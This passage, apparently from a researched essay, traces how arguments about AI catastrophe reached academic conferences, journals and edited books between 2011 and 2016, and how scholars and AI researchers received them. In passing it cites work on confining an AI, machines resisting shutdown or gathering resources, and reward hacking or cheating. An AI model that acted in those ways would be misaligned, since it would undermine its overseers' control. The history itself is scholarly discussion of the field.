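| Second PT-AI conference, 2013, and its book | Organiser and editor | Co-author of the chapter on the poll |
| JETAI issue, 2014 | Guest editor, signing as a member of FHI | Director of FHI |
| *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016 | Editor | n/a |

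Other contributors had helped to run the conferences. Ben Goertzel chaired AGI-12, and Goertzel's announcement lists Arel, Hutter and the neuroscientist Randal Koene as committee members. All three wrote for one of the two singularity collections. Dewey, who later wrote one of the new chapters in the 2016 book, helped with the practical side of AGI-Impacts.

### The sponsors

PT-AI thanks two sponsors of the Thessaloniki conference: EUCog, an EU-funded research network on cognitive systems and robotics that Müller coordinated, and Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed. Four scholarly associations, including the main American association for AI, were "academic" sponsors, which probably means they lent their names.

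EUCog also sponsored AGI-Impacts, together with an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens. Müller thanks both in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* but doesn't say who was behind Saving Homo Sapiens or how much either sponsor paid. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* instead lists the AGI community and AISB, a British society for AI research, as the sponsors.

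MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, offered $1,000 for the best work on safe designs or goals for AGI at the two Oxford conferences. The offer appears in the call for papers on the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* page. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, the prize went to Bill Hibbard for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour. Hibbard was a research associate at the institute.

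Private money may also have paid for some of the research. In January 2012 Sandberg (2012) forwarded to the Extropians' email list an advertisement for a three-year post on machine superintelligence in Bostrom's programme, with a salary of £29,099 to £39,107. The post was named after Alexander Tamas, a technology investor.

There is no sign that any sponsor chose papers. EUCog's field was much wider than AI risk, and the conference it supported in Thessaloniki opened with Dreyfus attacking the idea of the singularity. However, the organisers had influence over two of the sponsors as well as the programme.

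### Why MIRI wanted academic papers

In early 2011, a few months before he joined the institute's staff, Muehlhauser pointed out that it had gone ten years without publishing in an established peer-reviewed journal. He thought journal articles would make it look less like a cult and reassure donors who knew the difference between a journal and a conference. He also thought they would reach capable people who ignored work that was not peer-reviewed, and would attract criticism, some of which might be right.

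Muehlhauser thought the obstacle was partly language. Yudkowsky had used "volition" for what someone wants beneath a mistaken choice. A person who picks box A because she thinks it contains a diamond really wants box B if the diamond is there. Philosophers had already written extensively about such cases, distinguishing means from ends and asking what people would want if fully informed. Muehlhauser advised using the existing terms and citing the people who had developed them.

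He soon posted the opposite case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He argued that papers on websites seemed to have had more readers and more influence than papers in journals, that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and that reviewers disliked novelty. He thought it was easier to work with established academics, as Shulman was already doing.

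One reader supported the first of these points with a philosophy dissertation from Rutgers, a leading department. Its introduction named three inspirations, Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's self-published *Creating Friendly AI*, and discussed Yudkowsky's the most. Others defended peer review. One wrote that the criticisms in a "revise and resubmit" usually make a paper much better, and that review stops authors from misrepresenting their opponents or citing only the literature that suits them. Another suggested that the institute leave writing for journals to FHI.

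The institute chose to publish, and its peer-reviewed work from 2012 included papers for the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* and for conference proceedings, as well as the chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*. But the suggested division of labour roughly held in the *Minds and Machines* papers, since three of the four authors were at FHI and none was at the institute.

### Karnofsky's criticism

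The most detailed outside assessment came from Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he had written that the risks and benefits of AI deserved serious discussion and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them. But he did not think the institute was a good use of donors' money.

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained why at length. The institute had published few papers for the size of its staff. It had no impressive endorsements of its specific views, since its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with it about safety. It also seemed too selective about whose feedback it took seriously and put little effort into engaging with critics.

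His best example was the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then performs it, while a tool only displays it, as Google Maps does with a route. Karnofsky thought tools would be much safer and were the natural way to build software, so he looked for the institute's reasons for expecting agents. People referred him to Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, which mentioned machines that only answer questions and cited Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on their dangers. But Karnofsky found that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed such a machine would be an agent confined in a box. People also recommended Omohundro's 2008 paper, but Omohundro included having goals and acting on them in his definition of AI.

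This is a more serious criticism than a low publication count. The confinement paper appeared in *Minds and Machines*, so the journal's referees had apparently let the assumption stand. Authors in the same circle could then cite the paper as support.

Karnofsky was less convincing about tools. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky replied that a tool powerful enough to matter would be about as hard to design safely as an agent. A systems administrator gave a more practical answer. He routinely wrote programs that answered a question, and once they did so reliably, he let them act with as little human input as possible. Companies did much the same with language models, which by 2026 often worked as agents. Those who assumed that people would build agents were right, but they should have argued for it in 2012.

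Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, largely accepted the criticism. He said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or mistakes that the institute had never answered in clear writing. Another commenter found the institute's papers "fluffy" because they argued for things that seemed obvious, such as the arrival of human-level AI before 2100, but still thought publications were worth paying for because journalists would treat the authors as experts.

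### Did a small circle referee itself?

A sceptic could make a strong case for distrusting this literature. Müller organised conferences with money from his own network and Bostrom's programme. He invited Bostrom's best-known paper, took a post at Bostrom's institute, and did the final review of the JETAI papers himself. He then edited a book that included a poll he had written with Bostrom. In his 2014 editorial, he referred readers to a MIRI report by Sotala and Yampolskiy for a survey of the risks, to his own poll for a forecast, and to Bostrom's forthcoming book for more. A newcomer who followed these references would find several authorities that seemed separate but all came from two institutes and their associates.

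The usual defence, that referees did not know whose papers they were reading, is strongest for the Thessaloniki conference. Its 30-person programme committee included Bishop and only one person from FHI, Bostrom. At least five committee members had chapters in the resulting book, nearly all on subjects other than AI risk, so the overlap between referees and authors was normal for a small conference.

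The acceptance rates are also respectable, at 28 per cent for AGI-Impacts and 33 per cent for the second PT-AI conference. Müller explains that at least two referees read each of that conference's 103 abstracts without knowing who wrote it. The authors then openly reviewed one another's full papers, which led to nine more rejections.

However, a low acceptance rate does not rule out favouritism. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the 39 papers submitted to AGI-Impacts came from the two institutes and their associates. If referees accepted six of those and five of the other 29, the overall rate would still be 28 per cent, but insiders would have succeeded 60 per cent of the time and outsiders 17 per cent. Testing the charge would require separate figures for the two groups, which Müller does not give.

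The published opponents are better evidence. Müller published Dreyfus alongside Bostrom in *Minds and Machines*. He also included Bishop's chapter knowing that Bishop rejected the main worry, as he makes clear in his 2016 editorial. He published Kornai's argument against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in the JETAI issue, where Armstrong and colleagues also criticised Omohundro. Eight of the 12 authors in that issue worked at neither institute. People from outside both institutes edited the two singularity collections, which had the most sceptics.

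The circle did not shut out disagreement, so the strongest form of the charge is wrong. But one editor, who worked for an institute with a stake in the subject, chose the contents of both publications devoted entirely to risk, and the second was mostly a reprint of the first. The two are best counted as one editorial judgement. Many of the opponents also argued that superintelligence would never arrive, and few examined what would follow if it did. Shared assumptions about that question, such as the one Karnofsky noticed, were the most likely to go unchallenged.

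### The general philosophy journals

Acceptance by a leading general philosophy journal would have been a more independent test, because its editors and referees would have had no connection with Müller's conferences. Muehlhauser had advised starting with specialised journals such as *Minds and Machines* and trying *Noûs* or *The Journal of Philosophy* only after some successes, though he had little hope that those two would accept the work.

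Two papers came out in philosophy journals with a broader scope. Yampolskiy and Fox published their paper on safety engineering in *Topoi*, which mostly prints themed issues. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's seven-page "Why We Need Friendly AI" appeared in 2014 in *Think*, which the Royal Institute of Philosophy publishes for general readers. In his editorials of 2014 and 2016, Müller cites no paper on AI risk from *Mind*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* or *The Philosophical Review*. It is unclear whether those journals rejected such papers or received hardly any.

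## How far the venues made AI risk respectable

The claim that these venues made AI risk respectable could mean that scholars could now use its vocabulary without embarrassment, that they came to think the question deserved research, or that they accepted that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe. One of these can be true without the others, just as an astronomer may think asteroid impacts deserve study while considering a large one very unlikely this century.

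### The word "singularity"

Müller's three published judgements of the subject's reputation seem to conflict. Müller (2011) saw "a move towards respectability for a discussion of 'singularity'" in *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence, 3–4 October*, his report on the Thessaloniki conference. In his introduction to the *Minds and Machines* issue of 2012, he wrote of the "now acceptable notion" of machines surpassing human intelligence. Two years later, in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, he called the word "singularity" "pretty much discredited in academic circles", except in Chalmers's article and the debate about it.

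The verdicts are compatible, because an idea can become acceptable while people drop its old name. But Müller had little evidence for any of them. The four people he named in 2011 as discussing the singularity included Dreyfus, who had dismissed it as a religious hope, and Sandberg, whose talk was about copying brains. In 2014 he pointed out that none of the JETAI authors used the word "singularity" for the future of AI, and that only one submitted paper had it in the title or subtitle. But he had not used the word in his call for papers either, asking instead about AGI and "superintelligent machines", so the authors may have been following his wording.

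Müller disliked the word "singularity" because he associated it with Kurzweil's predictions, techno-optimism and transhumanism. He also thought discussions of the singularity encouraged amateurism and vitriol, even in some of the commentaries in *Singularity Hypotheses*.

Dropping the word "singularity" helped the argument for catastrophe by separating it from Kurzweil's forecasts, which it did not depend on. Authors who wrote about superintelligence or utility functions did not have to defend those forecasts, and critics had to find other objections.

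In other ways the change was cosmetic, because the doubts about whether each machine could design a much better one apply equally to an "intelligence explosion".

The old word "singularity" also lasted longer than Müller expected. In 2020 he used it as a section heading in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. In the 2026 revision, the heading is "Superintelligence & Existential Risk", although the word still appears in the text.

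Meanwhile, the research field had taken the more neutral name "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that people often define this field, openly or implicitly, as mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. The old concern therefore continued under a name that could also cover ordinary engineering work, such as making reliable brakes for self-driving cars.

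### Downloads and citations

Müller's figure of about 20,000 downloads for the JETAI papers in their first year suggests a wide readership for the whole issue. The journal's contents page, *Special Issue* (2014), shows that nearly all the interest was in one paper. These are the views and citations up to 9 June 2015, about 14 months after the first papers went online:

| Paper | Views | Citations |
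|---|---|---|
| Omohundro on the chess robot | 17,559 | 2 |
| Sandberg on brain emulations | 2,020 | 1 |
| Armstrong and colleagues on predictions | 702 | 1 |
| Brundage on machine ethics | 526 | 1 |
| Ted Goertzel on narrow and general AI | 194 | 1 |
| Yampolskiy on machines that cheat | 144 | 1 |
| Potapov and Rodionov on learning values | 97 | 1 |
| Kornai on Gewirth's argument | 62 | 2 |
| Ben Goertzel on GOLEM | 52 | 1 |

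Omohundro's paper had 82 per cent of the nine papers' 21,356 views. Sandberg's was a distant second, and the other seven had 1,777 between them. The publisher had promoted both Omohundro's and Sandberg's papers with press releases, one of which was about chess robots and Judgment Day, so the figures probably reflect the interest of journalists and the public more than that of scholars. They also leave out anyone who read a free copy elsewhere, as specialists often do.

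Müller's editorial in the same issue cites all nine papers, so it probably accounts for one citation of each. That would leave only two citations from elsewhere, one of Omohundro's paper and one of Kornai's. Fourteen months is too short to judge a paper's lasting influence, since other authors need time to respond and publish, but the citation counts do show that the early downloads did not reflect scholarly use.

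JETAI's impact factor for 2013 was 0.527, which means that its articles from the previous two years received about one citation for every two articles that year. By this measure, the journal had little prestige to give the arguments it published. The figure predates the special issue, so it doesn't measure the issue's influence.

The books have larger download totals. PT-AI reports about 15,000 downloads a year for the Thessaloniki proceedings and 41,000 for the papers from the second conference in their first year. But only three of the 30 chapters in the first book were on risk. The second book had 33 chapters, and only the poll of experts was on risk. If readers had downloaded every chapter of the second book equally often, the poll would account for about 1,240 of the 41,000 downloads. If Springer counted each chapter separately, one reader who downloaded the whole book would count as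 33 downloads.

### The AAAI presidents' statement

The reaction of leading AI researchers is better evidence of respectability than downloads. In January 2015 Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Eric Horvitz, a former president, published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement about the warnings then in the news. They noted that "several luminaries" had been speaking about a threat to humanity's future. Their best-known sentence was "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact."

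In his 2016 editorial, Müller quotes that sentence and adds that they urged colleagues to "join us in identifying and studying these risks". This gives the impression that they wanted research on doomsday scenarios. A longer extract in a forum discussion shows that "these risks" were programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine follows an instruction too literally. Their example was a self-driving car that runs over pedestrians after someone tells it to get to the airport as fast as possible.

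Müller was partly right, because Dietterich and Horvitz treated out-of-control superintelligence as another case of the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. They wanted people to work on the general problem but thought the extreme version far-fetched. The forum discussion got its odd title after a reader complained that the original post had cut the quotation short and misrepresented Dietterich and Horvitz.

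In the same month, both men signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit. The signatories, eventually more than 8,000, agreed that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was "both important and timely". They did not have to believe that a catastrophe was likely, or even possible. The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* called the letter "rather modest", and its modesty probably helps explain why so many people signed.

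That autumn, Dietterich and Horvitz published a longer version of their statement, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine. They dropped the sentence about science fiction. They now judged the risks of losing control of AI to be "very small and far in the future", but wrote that "scholarly work is needed on the longer-term concerns".

Dietterich and Horvitz also wrote that nobody had explored an intelligence explosion deeply in formal work, and that such a process seemed to conflict with the known limits of computation. McDermott had made a formal objection of this kind in 2012, and Muehlhauser and Salamon had answered it in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Dietterich and Horvitz had probably not come across this exchange, though they may have thought it too slight to mention. Their references include Good's 1965 paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,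 but nothing from the venues.

### A question that AI researchers already accepted

Some of the respectability that AI risk had in 2015 predated the venues. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) quotes a panel that the AAAI convened in 2008 and 2009. Its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion but agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Dietterich and Horvitz held a similar view six years later.

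Dietterich told Open Philanthropy in April 2014 that AI researchers considered safety "a legitimate object of study". He mentioned 1994 work by Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He thought the problem was that funding agencies preferred to pay for better AI. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. According to Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, Dietterich welcomed the money but repeated that mistakes and cyberattacks were the more realistic dangers.

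Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explained why someone might support research on superintelligence without expecting it soon. They argued that people insure their homes even though a fire is unlikely, and that a modest investment in safety research is likewise justified if the probability of superintelligence is not negligible. This comparison is better than Müller's aeroplane, because research, like insurance, is a limited expense that changes nothing else. It is still imperfect, because insurers know how often houses burn down and their customers know what a policy will pay, while supporters of safety research have no comparable figures.

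The same reasoning separated the question from the conclusion, which made the question easier to accept. A sceptic could support the research and still think its subject would never matter.

### Bostrom's book, famous physicists and better machines

In 2016 Müller wrote that the idea of existential risk from AI had "gained currency" since the JETAI issue. He credited *Superintelligence*, the newspaper article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the media coverage that followed, rather than his own publications.

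Timing cannot settle which of these mattered most, because most of the candidates fall between 2012 and 2015 in the timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). In 2012 Martin Rees helped to found a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk, with AI as its main topic. In 2003 he had placed Vinge and Kurzweil on or beyond the visionary fringe. The newspaper article appeared and the Future of Life Institute was founded in spring 2014. *Superintelligence* came out later that year, and the open letter and Musk's donation followed in 2015.

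*Research Priorities*, on which the organisers based the open letter, cites Chalmers's article on the intelligence explosion and Bostrom's 2012 paper on why machines might resist shutdown or gather resources. It also cites Yampolskiy on confining an AI and the Hibbard paper that had won the Singularity Institute's prize. But for Omohundro's argument it cites a 2007 talk rather than the widely downloaded JETAI paper. The venues therefore contributed something to the letter, though Dewey, who co-wrote *Research Priorities*, worked at FHI and so was not an outside reader.

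Arguments from the venues probably reached a wider audience mainly through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In it, he repeated the orthogonality thesis and used the results of his poll with Müller. The book's success is therefore only partly a rival explanation for AI risk becoming respectable, because he had developed some of its contents at the venues. But he would probably have written it without them, since he already had his own institute and a link with Oxford University Press.

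The newspaper article drew attention for a different reason, namely Hawking's fame and Russell's standing in AI. It compared people's response to AI to hearing that an alien civilisation would arrive in a few decades and merely promising to leave the lights on. The comparison is memorable but adds nothing to Good's or Bostrom's arguments. Dietterich and Horvitz remarked that most of the prominent people raising the alarm came from outside computer science, so fame had less effect on specialists.

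Progress in machine learning best explains the much larger change of the 2020s. In the 2026 revision of his encyclopedia entry, Müller says that more work on the ethics of AI and robotics had probably appeared since early 2020 than in all the years before. He adds that mainstream philosophy journals that "used to ignore AI and computing" now publish papers on the subject. Bostrom's and Chalmers's arguments had been in print for about a decade by then, but now anyone could talk to a capable language model, and the arguments seemed to be about something real.

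### What studies of the field say

Sociologists give more weight to organisation and money. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They say its ideas entered the mainstream in 2022, helped by large sums committed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. His company went bankrupt that year, but public interest kept growing. This suggests his money was not the main cause, though other donors remained.

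The venues have little or no place in these accounts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and then goes straight to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned their worries into five technical problems. One was "reward hacking", the kind of cheating that Yampolskiy had discussed in JETAI two years earlier. A short historical sketch has to leave things out, so their omission is weak evidence that the venues did not matter, but it does show that they did not become landmarks for the field.

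Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, writes that the field "was born outside of academia" because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. He is right that the early organisations grew mainly on private money. He published on risk in the academic venues more often than anyone else, but a chapter in a conference volume does not bring a laboratory, a research budget or students.

The poor reputation also lasted well beyond 2016. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, another researcher, says they reacted as if someone were "trying to recruit you to their religion". Proudfoot had made a similar accusation in *Singularity Hypotheses*. These lasting reactions among AI academics suggest that the venues had not made the subject broadly respectable.

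Muehlhauser's institute had chosen journals and edited books despite the delays, but many safety researchers later stopped seeking academic respect. Transformer describes how they came to publish on forums and preprint servers because even a fast conference takes about three months, and argues that in doing so they gave up "the inherited legitimacy of academia".

### Philosophy journals since 2024

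Philosophers, by contrast, discussed the old papers in more prominent venues than before. *Philosophical Studies*, a general philosophy journal, published Sharadin's and Gallow's criticisms of the instrumental convergence thesis, and later Southan, Ward and Semler's argument that rational agents need not preserve their goals. All three papers respond to claims Bostrom made in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, in the same journal, responds to both Chalmers and Bostrom. Müller still quotes the orthogonality thesis from the 2012 paper in his 2026 revision, citing his own article with Cannon against it and a 2024 paper by Leonard Dung in its favour.

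Of these papers, philosophers still discuss mainly Chalmers's and Bostrom's. GOLEM and Kornai's proposed proof have not become standard topics. This suggests that stating a general claim clearly mattered more than the venue. Philosophers can dispute a numbered premise or a named thesis without knowing anything about building AI.

Frequent criticism gave the arguments some respectability without showing that scholars agreed with them. The critics in *Philosophical Studies* thought the arguments important enough to examine, but judged them inadequate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says that hardly any scholarly publications make a rigorous and systematic case against existential risk, and names Müller and Cannon's article as an exception. That is somewhat unfair to Thorstad. But if many opponents prefer newspapers to journals, as the paper suggests, someone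 who reads only journals may overestimate how widely scholars accept the risk.

The conclusion that catastrophe is likely never gained general acceptance. In a 2017 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin wrote that much or all of the argument seemed to rest on "mere logical possibility". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the literature on existential risk from AI in *AI going rogue?* (2025) and found its speculative tendencies harmful to the regulation of present AI. They wanted to shift attention from the worst imaginable outcomes to how people use the technology. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey was far from expecting a catastrophe, but gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5 per cent chance, which is far too high to ignore.

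Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, observe that the argument has nevertheless become influential among powerful people in companies and governments. Müller reports in 2026 that avoiding existential risk has become a common theme at the major AI companies. He defends the discussion much as he did in 2014, arguing that philosophers who reject the arguments might be wrong, so the discussion can be worthwhile even if the probability is very low. But he now also cites a debate about "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of an enormous loss should outweigh moderate but nearly certain benefits, and warns that too much caution also has downsides.
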